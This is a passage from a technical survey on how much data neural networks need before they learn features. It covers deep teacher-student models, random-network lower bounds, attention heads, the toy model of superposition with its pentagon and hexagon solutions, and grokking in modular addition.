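For three or more hidden layers, Barbier and colleagues assume an activation function with neither a linear nor a quadratic term. This assumption keeps the number of equations manageable, but it also removes the shortcuts. With equal readouts and Gaussian weights, the overlaps $q_1,\dots,q_L$ of the $L$ layers maximise

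$$\frac{n}{d^2}\ln\frac{\Delta+1}{\Delta+1-K}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{k_{l-1}k_l}{d^2}\big[q_l+\ln(1-q_l)\big],\qquad K=g\big(q_L\,g(q_{L-1}\cdots g(q_1))\big),$$

where $k_0=d$. The quantity $K$ is the share of the labels' noiseless variance that the student explains. If the overlap of any one layer is zero, $K$ is zero too, so no layer is worth learning without the others and all of them specialise in a single transition.

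The cubic activation $\mathrm{He}_3/\sqrt6$ makes the effect of depth easy to calculate. The table is for a noise variance of 0.1, with every layer as wide as the input.

| Hidden layers | $n/d^2$ at the threshold | Examples per weight | Last layer's overlap just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 4.23 | 2.12 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 7.91 | 2.64 | 0.99 |

A target with three layers has three times as many weights as a target with one but needs about six times as much data. In the two- and three-layer cases, the earlier layers' overlaps are higher still. Errors in the first layer pass through every later nonlinearity, so the student's estimate of that layer must be very precise before any of the structure can be detected in the labels.

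Barbier and colleagues obtained the same ordering for tanh(2x) without its linear part, with up to five layers in the theory and three in simulations. The simulations were small, mostly with $d=50$. Some three-layer runs used $d=30$ because the sampler did not move away from its starting point in larger networks. In the theoretical curves for ordinary tanh, which has a linear part, a two-layer target also needs more data per layer than a one-layer target.

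### A single jump for both layers

In May 2026 Nguyen and Barbier gave a different account of networks with two hidden layers. They found that a student learns nothing until $n$ is of order $k_1d$, whatever the readouts. At that scale, it learns the first layer and the strongest second-layer features in one jump. With more data, the prediction error falls as $k_1d/n$.

The difference most likely comes from the linear part of the activation function. A student learning from a tanh teacher can learn the linear part of the labels from a number of examples of order $d$, far fewer than $k_1d$. It can then learn first-layer features through their effective readouts before it has learned anything about $W$. Without a linear term, neither step is possible, and the formula for deep targets already gives a joint transition. "Nothing is learned" below $k_1d$ can therefore be literally true only when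 there is no linear term. The two accounts give the same order of magnitude, since the tanh transition at 112,000 examples is 5.6 times $k_1d$, but they differ on whether the layers share one transition.

The same formula explains why the joint jump happens at this scale. The penalty for aligning with all $k_1d$ first-layer weights is proportional to their number, and the gain from explaining the labels is at most $n\ln(1+1/\Delta)$. The gain can therefore exceed the penalty only when $n$ is at least of order $k_1d$.

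A second-layer feature has only $k_1$ weights. Once the first layer is known, the formula for one hidden layer gives the threshold for recovering the feature, with $k_1$ in place of $d$. The strongest second-layer features pass this threshold immediately. If the readouts are proportional to $1/i$, the number that pass at the first jump is $\sqrt d$, up to a constant factor, and weaker features pass as the amount of data grows.

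With two layers, the error curve no longer shows this sequence. In a network with one hidden layer, power-law readouts made the error fall more slowly while new features were still appearing. In the two-layer network, the first layer contributes an error of order $k_1d/n$ from the jump onwards, and the second layer adds an error of at most the same order. The total error therefore follows the same power law whether the student has recovered a few second-layer features or all of them. Sampling experiments by Nguyen and Barbier agree with these predictions.

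### A layer-by-layer stand-in for gradient descent

The expensive first layer also appears in a theory closer to actual training. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, replace gradient descent with a simpler procedure. At each layer they take the current representation $\mathbf z$ of every example and compute the matrix

$$\hat{\mathbf C}=\frac1n\sum_{\text{examples}}y\,\mathbf z\mathbf z^{\top}.$$

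The procedure keeps the eigenvectors of the matrix with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value, along with the direction most correlated with the labels. It then projects the data onto these directions and applies random weights and a nonlinearity to produce the next layer's representation. This imitates, one layer at a time, the early stage of training from very small weights, when each neuron's weights grow fastest along the matrix's leading eigenvectors.

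One test target has a small set of intermediate features, each a quadratic function of the input, and a label that depends on a quadratic combination of them. With $d=100$ inputs and 10 intermediate features, the theory puts the threshold for learning the first layer at the scale of $d^2\times10=100{,}000$ examples. A method with fixed features would need on the order of $d^4$, or 100 million, to do better than guessing. Once the first layer is learned, the remaining problem is a quadratic function of only 10 variables, which takes far fewer examples. Data sufficient to learn the intermediate features are therefore also sufficient to learn the label. In simulations with $d$ between 80 and 140, error fell and first-layer overlap rose at the same predicted scale.

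Dandi and colleagues also predicted the number of images, $n$, at which individual features would emerge when learning to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For each of the first six eigenvectors in two layers, they compared the estimate from $n$ images with the estimate from a much larger sample. The agreement rose close to the predicted $n$ each time. This tested the predictions on real data, but only for the features their own procedure learns, and not whether ordinary gradient descent acquires the same features at the same $n$. In one experiment they trained a network by gradient descent one layer at a time, and each layer moved towards the procedure's directions during its training.

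Adding layers to the student can make a given layered target easier to learn. This is consistent with the finding that deeper targets need more data, because that finding is about adding layers to the teacher, which makes the target itself more complicated.

### A lower bound from random networks

The replica calculations become unwieldy for general deep networks, and they do not cover attention. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, use a simpler quantity, the probability that a network with random weights matches the target before any training. From this probability they derive a lower bound on the number of examples needed.

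Their measure of success is the alignment between the network's function $f$ and the target $y$:

$$A=\frac{\langle f,y\rangle}{\langle y,y\rangle},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is an average of the product over inputs. For a target of variance 1, the mean squared error is at least $(1-A)^2$. An alignment near 1 is therefore necessary for good predictions, though not sufficient.

As before, the posterior weights each network by $\exp(-\text{loss}/2\kappa)$, where the loss is the sum of squared training errors and $\kappa$ plays the role of the noise variance. The probability that a trained network has alignment at least $a$ is a fraction:

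1. The numerator is the average of $\exp(-\text{loss}/2\kappa)$ over random networks, counting only those with $A\ge a$. The exponential is never greater than 1, so the numerator is at most $\Pr_0(A\ge a)$, the probability that a random network is aligned.
2. The denominator is the same average over all random networks. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. If a random network has an average squared error $c$ per example, the denominator is at least $e^{-cn/2\kappa}$.

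Together these give

$$\Pr(A\ge a\mid\text{data})\le e^{cn/2\kappa}\,\Pr\nolimits_0(A\ge a).$$

A trained network is unlikely to be aligned unless the right-hand side is close to 1 or larger, which requires

$$n\gtrsim\frac{2\kappa}{c}\,\ln\frac{1}{\Pr_0(A\ge a)}.$$

With $\kappa=1$ and $c=2$, each example can raise the bound by at most a factor of $e$. If only one random network in $e^{1000}$ matches the target, learning takes at least about 1,000 examples.

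The bound becomes useless when $\kappa$ is close to zero, because it then permits learning from almost no data. Rubin and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that one should use an effective $\kappa$ of order 1 in such cases. The bound also concerns the target function as a whole. Relating it to individual features requires asking how the rare random networks that match the target by chance do so.

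### Comparing the costs of three patterns

When a rare event happens, it usually happens in the most likely of the ways it could. Rubin and colleagues therefore consider a few patterns that the hidden neurons could follow, estimate the negative log probability of a match under each, and pick the pattern with the smallest value. They use this pattern to predict both the scale of the data requirement and how the trained network will represent the feature.

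In this example, a network with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons learns a cubic target, $\mathrm{He}_3(\mathbf w_*\cdot\mathbf x)$, where $\mathbf w_*$ has length 1. Each input weight has prior variance $1/d$ and each output weight has prior variance $1/N$. The estimates below omit constant factors.

Without feature learning, the hidden neurons stay random, and only their combination in the output matches the target. A random network's component along a particular cubic function has a variance of order $1/d^3$, so the probability that this component reaches size 1 is about $e^{-d^3}$, which has a negative logarithm of about $d^3$.

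In **Gaussian feature learning**, every neuron becomes more sensitive to $\mathbf w_*$, and none stands out. The weights still average zero, but their variance in this direction grows by a factor $D$. This adds a penalty of about $D$ per neuron and raises the cubic component's variance to $(D/d)^3$. The total penalty is $ND+(d/D)^3$, which reaches its minimum of about $(Nd)^{3/4}$ when $D$ is about $(d^3/N)^{1/4}$.

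In **specialisation**, a group of $M$ neurons aligns with $\mathbf w_*$ while the rest stay random. A random neuron's projection onto $\mathbf w_*$ has variance $1/d$, so the negative log-probability of a projection of size 1 is about $d$ per neuron. The $M$ output weights must also add up to about 1. Their sum has variance $M/N$, so this adds about $N/M$. The total, $Md+N/M$, is smallest when $M=\sqrt{N/d}$, where it is about $\sqrt{Nd}$.

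| Pattern | Cost | With $N=d=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| No feature learning | $d^3$ | 1,000,000,000 |
| Gaussian feature learning | $(Nd)^{3/4}$ | 32,000 |
| Specialisation | $\sqrt{Nd}$ | 1,000 |

Specialisation is favoured by a wide margin, so a few neurons are predicted to align with $\mathbf w_*$ once $n$ is of order $d$. It remains the favoured pattern until the width reaches about $d^5$.

The figure of 1,000 leaves out the constants, so the real threshold could be several hundred examples or many thousand. The method predicts only the scaling exponent. If width and input dimension both double, the data requirement should double too.

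Rubin and colleagues tested this on networks trained by Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise that samples from the posterior in the long run. When they set $N=d$, the amount of data needed for alignment to pass 0.1 grew in proportion to $d$. Passing 0.1 is a much weaker condition than a close match. In a separate experiment with $d=40$ and 1,600 examples, the number of specialised neurons grew in proportion to $\sqrt N$, as predicted.

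Different ways of representing a feature can have the same cost. Rubin and colleagues tested a classification task where the label depended on whether two inputs had the same sign, using ReLU neurons instead of the bounded activation function of the earlier tests. A wider network could either align more neurons or give a single neuron larger weights, and the trained networks gave a single neuron larger weights. The calculation correctly predicted how the weights grew with width, but it could not predict which pattern would appear because both had a cost of $\sqrt{Nd}$.

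### When the feature moves to another layer

With two hidden layers of widths $N_1$ and $N_2$, the same cubic target has more possible solutions. One uses a variant of specialisation that Rubin and colleagues call magnetisation, in which all neurons in a layer shift slightly towards a feature.

| First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| stays random | stays random | $d^3$ |
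| stays random | some neurons align with $\mathbf w_*\cdot\mathbf x$ | $\sqrt{N_2d}$ |
| some neurons align with $\mathbf w_*\cdot\mathbf x$ | all neurons shift slightly towards the cubic target | $(N_1N_2d)^{1/3}$ |

If all the widths grow in proportion to $d$, the last two amounts of data required are both proportional to $d$. In networks with $N_1=N_2=d$, the curves of alignment against $n/d$ coincided for different values of $d$, and alignment rose more steeply in larger networks. This supports the exponent and the claim that features are learned abruptly. The value of $n/d$ at which alignment rises comes from the experiment, not from the theory.

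Widening the first layer makes the last pattern less favourable but doesn't affect the one before it, so the feature should move from the first layer to the second when the first layer's width $N_1$ exceeds some multiple of $\sqrt{N_2d}$. Rubin and colleagues observed this change in small networks with $d=N_2=10$ and 400 examples. As they widened the first layer, the number of specialised neurons in it at first grew roughly as $N_1^{1/3}$. Then neurons in the second layer began to align with $\mathbf w_*\cdot\mathbf x$, and the first layer looked nearly random again.

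A researcher who searched only the first layer of the wider networks would wrongly conclude that they had too little data to learn the feature. In these networks, a later layer recovers a direction that no single earlier neuron represents. This is possible because the target depends on only one input direction, and a random first layer preserves enough information for the second layer to reconstruct it. This resembles learning the product of two weight matrices without learning either factor. By contrast, each second-layer neuron in the teacher of Barbier and colleagues combines many nonlinear first-layer features, and an untrained first layer cannot replace them.

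### Attention heads

The same method gives a prediction for attention, which transformers use to move information between positions in a text. Rubin and colleagues analysed a single attention layer with $H$ heads. Its input is a sequence of $L$ tokens, each a list of $d$ random Gaussian numbers. For every pair of tokens $\mathbf x^a$ and $\mathbf x^b$, head $h$ computes a score $(\mathbf x^a)^{\top}\mathbf A_h\mathbf x^b$. For each $a$, a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to average a linear readout $\mathbf w_h\cdot\mathbf x^b$ over the tokens.

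The target is

$$y=\frac{1}{\sqrt{L(L-1)}}\sum_{a,b}x^a_1\,x^b_2\,x^b_3 ,$$

where the subscripts number the entries of a token. A head can produce this product by linking the first entry of one token to the second entry of another, which requires a large entry $(1,2)$ in $\mathbf A_h$, and then reading out the third entry. Swapping the roles of entries 2 and 3 works equally well. The matrix entry and the readout together make up a very small circuit.

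If all the heads keep random attention matrices, the cost of matching the target is about $Ld^3$. Now suppose that one head, or a fixed number of them, gives the relevant matrix entry an average value of $s/d$. Each entry has prior variance $1/d^2$, so the shift costs about $s^2$. It also makes the rest of the match more likely, with a remaining cost of $HLd^3/s^2$. The total is smallest when the two parts are equal, at

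$$\sqrt{HLd^3}.$$

With few heads this is far below $Ld^3$, so the theory predicts that a few heads will specialise. It also predicts that making sequences four times as long only doubles the number of training sequences needed, whereas random attention would need four times as many.

The experiments used two heads, token dimensions of 8 and 16, and 350 to 1,000 training sequences of up to 720 tokens each. When Rubin and colleagues plotted alignment against $n/\sqrt{Ld^3}$, the curves from different settings coincided. This is good evidence for the dependence on sequence length, but two values of $d$ test its exponent only weakly, and the experiments did not vary the number of heads. The tokens were also independent of one another, unlike words in a text, and the network had only one layer. A head in a language model often relies on what earlier layers have computed, and Rubin and colleagues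 list how features spread through transformers among the problems their method does not yet cover.

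## Sample size and feature geometry in the toy model of superposition

In the networks described so far, a student had to find a teacher's hidden directions. In the toy model of superposition, a network instead has to reproduce its own input, which the experimenter builds from a known list of features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the network fewer dimensions than features in order to study superposition. In the smallest version, one can draw every feature on paper, calculate when a Bayesian learner should acquire the next one, and check whether gradient training does the same.

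### A small autoencoder with known features

An input $\mathbf x$ is a list of $N$ numbers, one per feature. Each number is usually zero and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the input into $m$ hidden dimensions, with $m<N$, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$\mathbf h=W\mathbf x,\qquad \hat{\mathbf x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf h+\mathbf b).$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$. The feature counts as represented if $W_i$ has an appreciable length, typically around 1, and as unrepresented if the length is close to 0. This measure differs from the overlap because there is no correct direction to compare $W_i$ with. Any arrangement of columns works if the output layer can decode it. An unrepresented feature is also absent rather than part of a blend.

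The loss is the squared error weighted by each feature's importance, which is the analogue of readout strength. Without the ReLU, the best network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest. Adding the ReLU lets the network store more features if they are sparse, because sparse features are rarely active together and so rarely interfere, and a negative bias removes small errors.

With two features and one hidden dimension, the network can store only the first feature, with $W=(1,0)$, or both in opposite directions, with $W=(1,-1)$. If each feature is active with probability $p$ and the second has importance $I$ relative to the first, dropping the second and always guessing its average gives an expected loss of $I(p/3-p^2/4)$. Storing both gives no loss unless both are active, when they partly cancel, so the expected loss is $(1+I)p^2/6$. For $p=0.1$, storing both is better when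 $I$ exceeds about 0.06. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks also switch sharply between such arrangements as importance or sparsity changes. They used effectively unlimited data, so a feature too unimportant to store would have stayed missing however many examples they trained the network on.

### Pentagons and hexagons

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) varied the sample size in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Their model had two hidden dimensions and six features, all equally important and equally frequent. Exactly one feature was active in each example, which is the limit of high sparsity.

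The six columns of $W$ are then arrows in a plane. In the solutions that matter here, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the six features, and a hexagon represents all six. The table gives their properties, with the separate errors calculated from the published lengths and biases.

| | Pentagon | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each represented column | 1.17 | 1.32 |
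| Bias of each represented feature | −0.28 | −0.62 |
| Squared error when a represented feature is active | 0.016 | 0.048 |
| Squared error when the missing feature is active | 0.333 | none missing |
| Average loss | 0.06874 | 0.04819 |

The hexagon's arrows are 60 degrees apart, compared with 72 for the pentagon, so neighbouring features interfere more and the network needs a stronger negative bias to suppress the interference. That bias also removes weak signals, so the hexagon outputs zero for any feature whose value is below 0.35, compared with 0.21 for the pentagon. The pentagon is therefore three times as accurate on the five features it stores, but the sixth feature, which it doesn't store, accounts for about 80% of its loss.

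### Weighing fit against complexity

The hexagon has the lower loss, but with few examples the posterior gives more probability to the pentagon. Chen and colleagues explain this with singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. Its main quantity is the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the posterior's normalising constant. (The free entropy of the earlier sections is the same idea with the opposite sign.) For a region $R$ of weight space around a solution $w^*$, the local free energy is

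$$F_n(R)=-\ln\int_R e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw\;\approx\; nL(w^*)+\lambda\ln n+c,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $L_n$ the average loss on them, $L$ the expected loss on new examples and $\varphi$ the prior. The region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability.

$\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights must be set. The volume of weights near $w^*$ whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of $L(w^*)$ shrinks like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, apart from logarithmic factors. With $n$ examples, an extra loss below about $1/n$ hardly lowers the posterior density, so the relevant region has $\varepsilon$ of about $1/n$ and a volume of order $n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of this volume gives the term $\lambda\ln n$.

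If the loss rises quadratically in $D$ directions and is flat in all others, the volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{D/2}$ and $\lambda=D/2$. The network has 18 parameters, with 12 entries in $W$ and 6 biases. Rotating the whole hexagon doesn't change the loss, so the loss rises in 17 directions and $\lambda=8.5$. The pentagon doesn't represent the sixth feature, so that feature's bias and the two coordinates of its column can also vary without changing the loss, as long as the bias stays negative and the column stays short. That leaves 14 directions, so $\lambda=7$.

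### The crossing from five features to six

The loss term grows in proportion to $n$ and the complexity term only as $\ln n$, so the hexagon must win eventually. To find out when, Chen and colleagues also need the constants $c$. They assume that the prior contributes most of the difference. Under a standard Gaussian prior, a solution's contribution is half the sum of its squared weights, which is 3.62417 for the pentagon and 6.37767 for the hexagon. The two free energies are equal when

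$$n\,(0.04819-0.06874)+(8.5-7)\ln n+(6.37767-3.62417)=0 .$$

At $n=601$ the three terms are $-12.35$, $9.60$ and $2.75$, which sum to zero. Each example contains one feature, so each feature appears about 100 times before the hexagon becomes the more probable solution.

Under the formula, probability shifts gradually between two distinct solutions as the number of examples grows. The hexagon has about 14% of their combined probability at 500 examples and about 86% at 700.

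To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues drew weights from the posterior by Monte Carlo sampling, using ten data sets for each sample size, and counted the corners of the resulting polygons. The hexagon became more common than the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. This is a better test of a threshold's location than the informed runs of the earlier sections, because the samplers started from random weights and moved back and forth between polygons, so the time they spent at each one reflects its probability. They could move this freely only because the network is tiny and the data set small. At 4,000 examples most samplers stayed close to where they started, usually at a version of the pentagon.

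The figure of 601 depends on the prior and the assumed noise level. Without the prior's contribution, the crossing would be at about 445. The data contain no noise, but the Bayesian learner has to assume some. The calculation uses the full squared error, which amounts to a noise variance of 1/2, whereas the probability model that Chen and colleagues write down halves the squared error, which amounts to a variance of 1. Halving the error has the same effect on the posterior as halving the number of examples, so it would move the crossing to about 1,200. The sampling results fit the calculation with the full squared error.

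The crossing moves in proportion to the assumed noise variance, so the threshold depends on that assumption as well as on the data. This learner is not Bayes-optimal in the sense of the earlier sections, because it is not given the process that generated the data, and no setting of its 18 weights reproduces the data exactly.

### Gradient training stops at five

Chen and colleagues then trained the same network by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples. With this much data, the free-energy formula makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon, and the posterior samples were mostly hexagons too.

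One set of runs started with the network near a square, which represents four features, and another set of 400 runs started from samples from the posterior given only 100 examples. The loss stayed on long plateaus, each at the level of a known solution, and dropped suddenly between them. Some runs went from a square to a pentagon, but none was observed going from a pentagon to a hexagon. The researchers suggest that this step may be possible but very unlikely at any given moment.

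The shape of the loss helps explain this. When the sixth feature's column is zero and its bias is negative, the ReLU outputs zero for that feature on every input. Small changes to the column or the bias then have no effect, so their gradient is zero. The column's two entries and the bias are the same three free numbers that give the pentagon its low learning coefficient. This flatness makes the pentagon probable in small samples, and it also gives gradient descent no signal to add the missing feature.

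Some pentagons did improve when training raised the missing feature's bias to $1/12$, the feature's average value. This lowers the loss from 0.06874 to 0.06180 without representing the feature. Chen and colleagues show that the loss around this solution curves upwards in every direction except rotation. The solution is a local minimum, so small downhill steps cannot lead from it to the hexagon.

Neubauer and Assis later reproduced these experiments and extended them to less sparse inputs, with 1,024 examples and 200 random seeds per setting. Runs that started near a square seldom reached a hexagon, even where the hexagon was the best solution. In a few trial runs, a step size ten times larger produced hexagons more often. Neubauer and Assis attribute the poor solutions mainly to "dead" neurons, which start with a short column and a large negative bias and then never change.

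Their inputs take only the values 0 and 1, so the sample sizes are not comparable. When only one feature is active, columns of length $\sqrt2$ arranged in a hexagon, with biases of $-1$, reconstruct such inputs perfectly. Still, a larger step size adds no data, so its effect suggests that optimisation was the obstacle.

### Do training transitions have Bayesian counterparts?

Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: if training moves from one solution to another, the posterior also switches from the first to the second at some sample size. This might hold even though training misses a Bayesian transition here. A transition in the posterior need not appear in training, because the posterior favors whichever region has more total probability, however far apart the regions are, while gradient descent needs a path between them. A barrier or a long flat stretch can block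 training without changing which region has more probability.

Training moves to solutions with lower loss. If the constants $c$ are equal, the free energies of two solutions cross only if the one with lower loss has a higher learning coefficient $\lambda$, so the hypothesis implies that each drop in loss should come with a rise in $\lambda$. Chen and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ during training by sampling weights near the current ones, and the estimate rose at every transition they observed. Neubauer and Assis also found that solutions with lower loss tended to have higher estimates.

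In a stricter test, Chen and colleagues compared the free energies for the eight kinds of transition seen in training, this time including the constants. Six appear to have a Bayesian counterpart. The step from a square to a pentagon, for example, has a predicted crossing at about 380 examples. The other two, which both involve squares with several features switched off, are inconclusive because their crossings would occur at such small sample sizes that slight errors in $\lambda$ or $c$ could remove them.

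This is fairly weak support, because training often builds structure step by step, and complexity would rise with each step whether or not the posterior was involved.

The hypothesis also does not predict how much data a network needs to make a transition during training. When the bias of the pentagon's missing feature rises, $\lambda$ goes from 7 to 8.5 and the loss falls by only 0.00694. By the formula, the posterior should begin to favor the new solution at about 1,600 examples, but networks trained on 1,000 examples made the transition. Gradient descent takes an available downhill step even if the posterior still favors the simpler solution. A sudden drop in training loss is therefore no evidence that the data set has just passed a Bayesian threshold.

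Later work has tried to bring the two pictures closer together. According to *Almost Bayesian* (2025), the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent is the posterior adjusted for how accessible each region is, and accessibility depends on the learning coefficient. On this account, training may rarely reach a solution even if it has a high posterior probability. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of the current weights as a small Bayesian model and uses it to study the network at one point in training, without assuming that training ends up where the full posterior is concentrated. Simon and colleagues describe the wider programme as an attempt to understand training as a sequence of phase transitions governed by the geometry of the loss.

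### Storing examples before features

The pentagon leaves a feature out rather than blending it with others. The toy model does have a blended stage when there are many features and few examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained networks with two hidden dimensions on data with 10,000 features, of which about ten were active in each example. They scaled every example to length 1 and varied the size of the data set.

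With few examples, the columns of $W$ were scattered without order, but the hidden vectors $\mathbf h$ of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network had stored the examples themselves, each a blend of about ten features. With many examples, the columns for five features formed a pentagon and the other 9,995 columns were very short. With intermediate numbers of examples, there was no clear structure, and the test loss rose and then fell.

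These blends are much less useful for prediction than those of the universal phase. The test loss peaked at about 1.01, slightly worse than the loss of 1 that a network would get by always outputting zero. The experiment supports the claim that blends come before features, but not that the blended stage predicts well.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whom Henighan and colleagues invited to comment, investigated what determines the switch. Changing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did not move it. When he changed how often features were active, the switch stayed at the point where each feature had appeared in roughly ten examples. This resembles the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, in which each unit of knowledge needs a fixed number of relevant examples. The rule is approximate and fits less well with more hidden dimensions. Even in the original setting, networks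 began to store features at about 5,000 examples in one laboratory's runs and about 20,000 in Jermyn's, and nobody found out why.

### When the network is too narrow

In those experiments, nearly all of the 10,000 features went unrepresented even with the largest data sets, because two dimensions cannot hold that many. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studied how many features a network represents as its width $m$ grows. Its theory uses the expected loss over all possible inputs, so it does not cover the effect of having too few examples. The main experiment had $N=10{,}000$ equally important features, of which $E=50$ were active on average.

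In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with columns of appreciable length and one with columns of almost zero length, even though all the features had the same statistics. As the width grew, the first group expanded until it included every feature. Guo and colleagues call this a continuous phase transition because the fraction of represented features rises to 1 without a jump, although each individual feature is still either clearly stored or almost absent.

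The width at which every feature is represented follows from comparing two costs. Let an active feature have mean value $\bar v$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If the network drops a feature, it adds an error of about

$$(\bar v^2+\sigma^2)\,\frac EN,$$

whatever the width. If the network stores the feature, the error comes from interference with the other active features. The squared overlap between two stored directions is typically about $1/m$, so the interference weakens as the network gets wider. With the best choice of bias and column length, the error is about

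$$\frac{2\sigma^2E^2}{Nm}\ln\frac NE .$$

The two costs are of similar size when the width is near

$$m^*\sim E\ln\frac NE,$$

up to a constant factor that depends on the distribution of feature values. For $E=50$ and $N=10{,}000$ this expression is about 265. Doubling the total number of features raises it only to 300, while doubling the number active at once raises it to 461. The width a network needs therefore depends much more on how many features occur together than on how many exist. In experiments with different values of $E$, the measured critical widths followed this formula.

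When some features are more frequent than others, the network represents the frequent ones first and the rarest last. Frequent features also get more room, so they have less interference. The critical width increases because storing the rarest features has little benefit.

Data thresholds predict the same order when frequency stands in for strength, so finding this order in real models does not show whether data or width was the limit. If a larger language model represents rare concepts that a smaller one lacks, the smaller model may have had enough text but too few dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) provides some evidence that width limits language models in this way. It reports that their loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to width, as it does in toy models that store many overlapping features. However, this result concerns total loss and does not identify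 which features a particular model has dropped.

Guo and colleagues assume that interference is Gaussian and treat correlations between features only in a simple form. Their theory also does not cover finite data sets, so it cannot show how the two kinds of threshold interact. An experiment could separate them by varying width and data independently. If a feature is missing because the network is too narrow, adding dimensions should help the network learn it, but adding examples will not. If the network has too few examples, adding more should help, but widening it will not and may even make its predictions worse, as it did for Nguyen and Barbier's student networks. Neither shortage explains the missing sixth feature in the pentagon, since two dimensions and 1,000 examples are enough for a hexagon. The experiment would therefore also need to vary the starting weights and the step size.

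## Modular addition: the data needed before a known circuit forms

Adding modulo $p$ means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by $p$, as on a clock with $p$ hours. For $p=7$, the sum of 5 and 4 is 2. A network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so it starts with no information about their order. Many experiments use $p=113$, which gives $113^2=12{,}769$ possible ordered pairs of inputs. Experimenters train the network on some of these pairs and test it on the rest.

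Interpretability researchers found the circuit for modular addition by reverse-engineering trained networks, whereas the experimenter chose the features in the toy model of superposition. Researchers can vary the amount of training data to see how much a network needs before the circuit forms.

Networks often learn this task in two stages. They first reach 100% accuracy on the training questions while still failing on the test questions. Much later, with no change in the data, test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues discovered this pattern, called grokking, in 2021.

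### Addition by rotation

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer, after grokking, adds numbers by adding angles. It places the numbers around a circle, with $a$ at the angle $2\pi ka/p$. The whole number $k$ is a frequency, which sets how many times the sequence from 0 to $p-1$ goes around. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, summarise the circuit in three steps:

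1. The embedding layer turns $a$ and $b$ into the cosines and sines of their angles, for a few frequencies.
2. The middle layers multiply these to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using identities such as $\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$.
3. The output layer gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\sum_k\cos\big(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p\big)$.

For the right answer, $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$, so every cosine equals 1.

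With $p=7$ and $k=1$, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. The two angles add up to 462.9 degrees, a full turn plus 102.9, which is the angle of the number 2. Adding angles gives the sum modulo 7 because a full turn leads back to the same point on the circle. The table gives the scores for two frequencies.

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
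|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Adding the second frequency increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. For $p=113$, frequency 1 alone would put the correct answer only 0.0015 ahead of its neighbours, so using several frequencies makes it much easier to distinguish.

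The frequencies serve as the target features. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on the whole addition table for $p=23$. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. A neuron's initial random weights contain some of every frequency. He, Wang and colleagues show that the frequency with the largest starting size and the best-aligned phase outgrows the rest.

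In the standard task, all frequencies matter equally for the labels, so it cannot show whether a network learns stronger features first. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) changed the task by encoding the numbers with three frequencies of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them from strongest to weakest. This was the order within one training run, with the amount of data held fixed.

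### Why memorising becomes more expensive

Varma and colleagues explain grokking by comparing two kinds of circuit that can both answer the training questions, one by memorising the answers and the other by computing them with a general rule. Once every training answer is right, the network can still reduce its loss by giving the right answers higher scores, but this takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with a small weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Training with weight decay should therefore end with most of the norm in the more efficient circuit.

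The memorising circuit has to store each new example, so its efficiency falls as the data set grows. The general circuit already gives the right answer to the new example and needs no change. With a handful of examples, the memorising circuit should be more efficient. The two circuits are equally efficient at some larger size, called the critical data-set size, and beyond it the general circuit is more efficient.

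Grokking also requires the general circuit to be learned more slowly than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which gradient descent adjusted the strengths of two fixed answer tables. The general table was correct on all questions, while the memorising table was correct only on the training questions. When the general table had half the norm of the memorising table but started much more slowly, the test loss fell after a delay. When the general table had the higher norm, the test loss never fell. When both tables started equally fast, there was no delay.

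This comparison resembles the one between the pentagon and the hexagon, since weight decay acts like a Gaussian prior on the weights. But the crossing between the pentagon and the hexagon depended on the assumed noise, whereas the critical size should not depend on the strength of weight decay, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. The argument does not determine a numerical value for the critical size.

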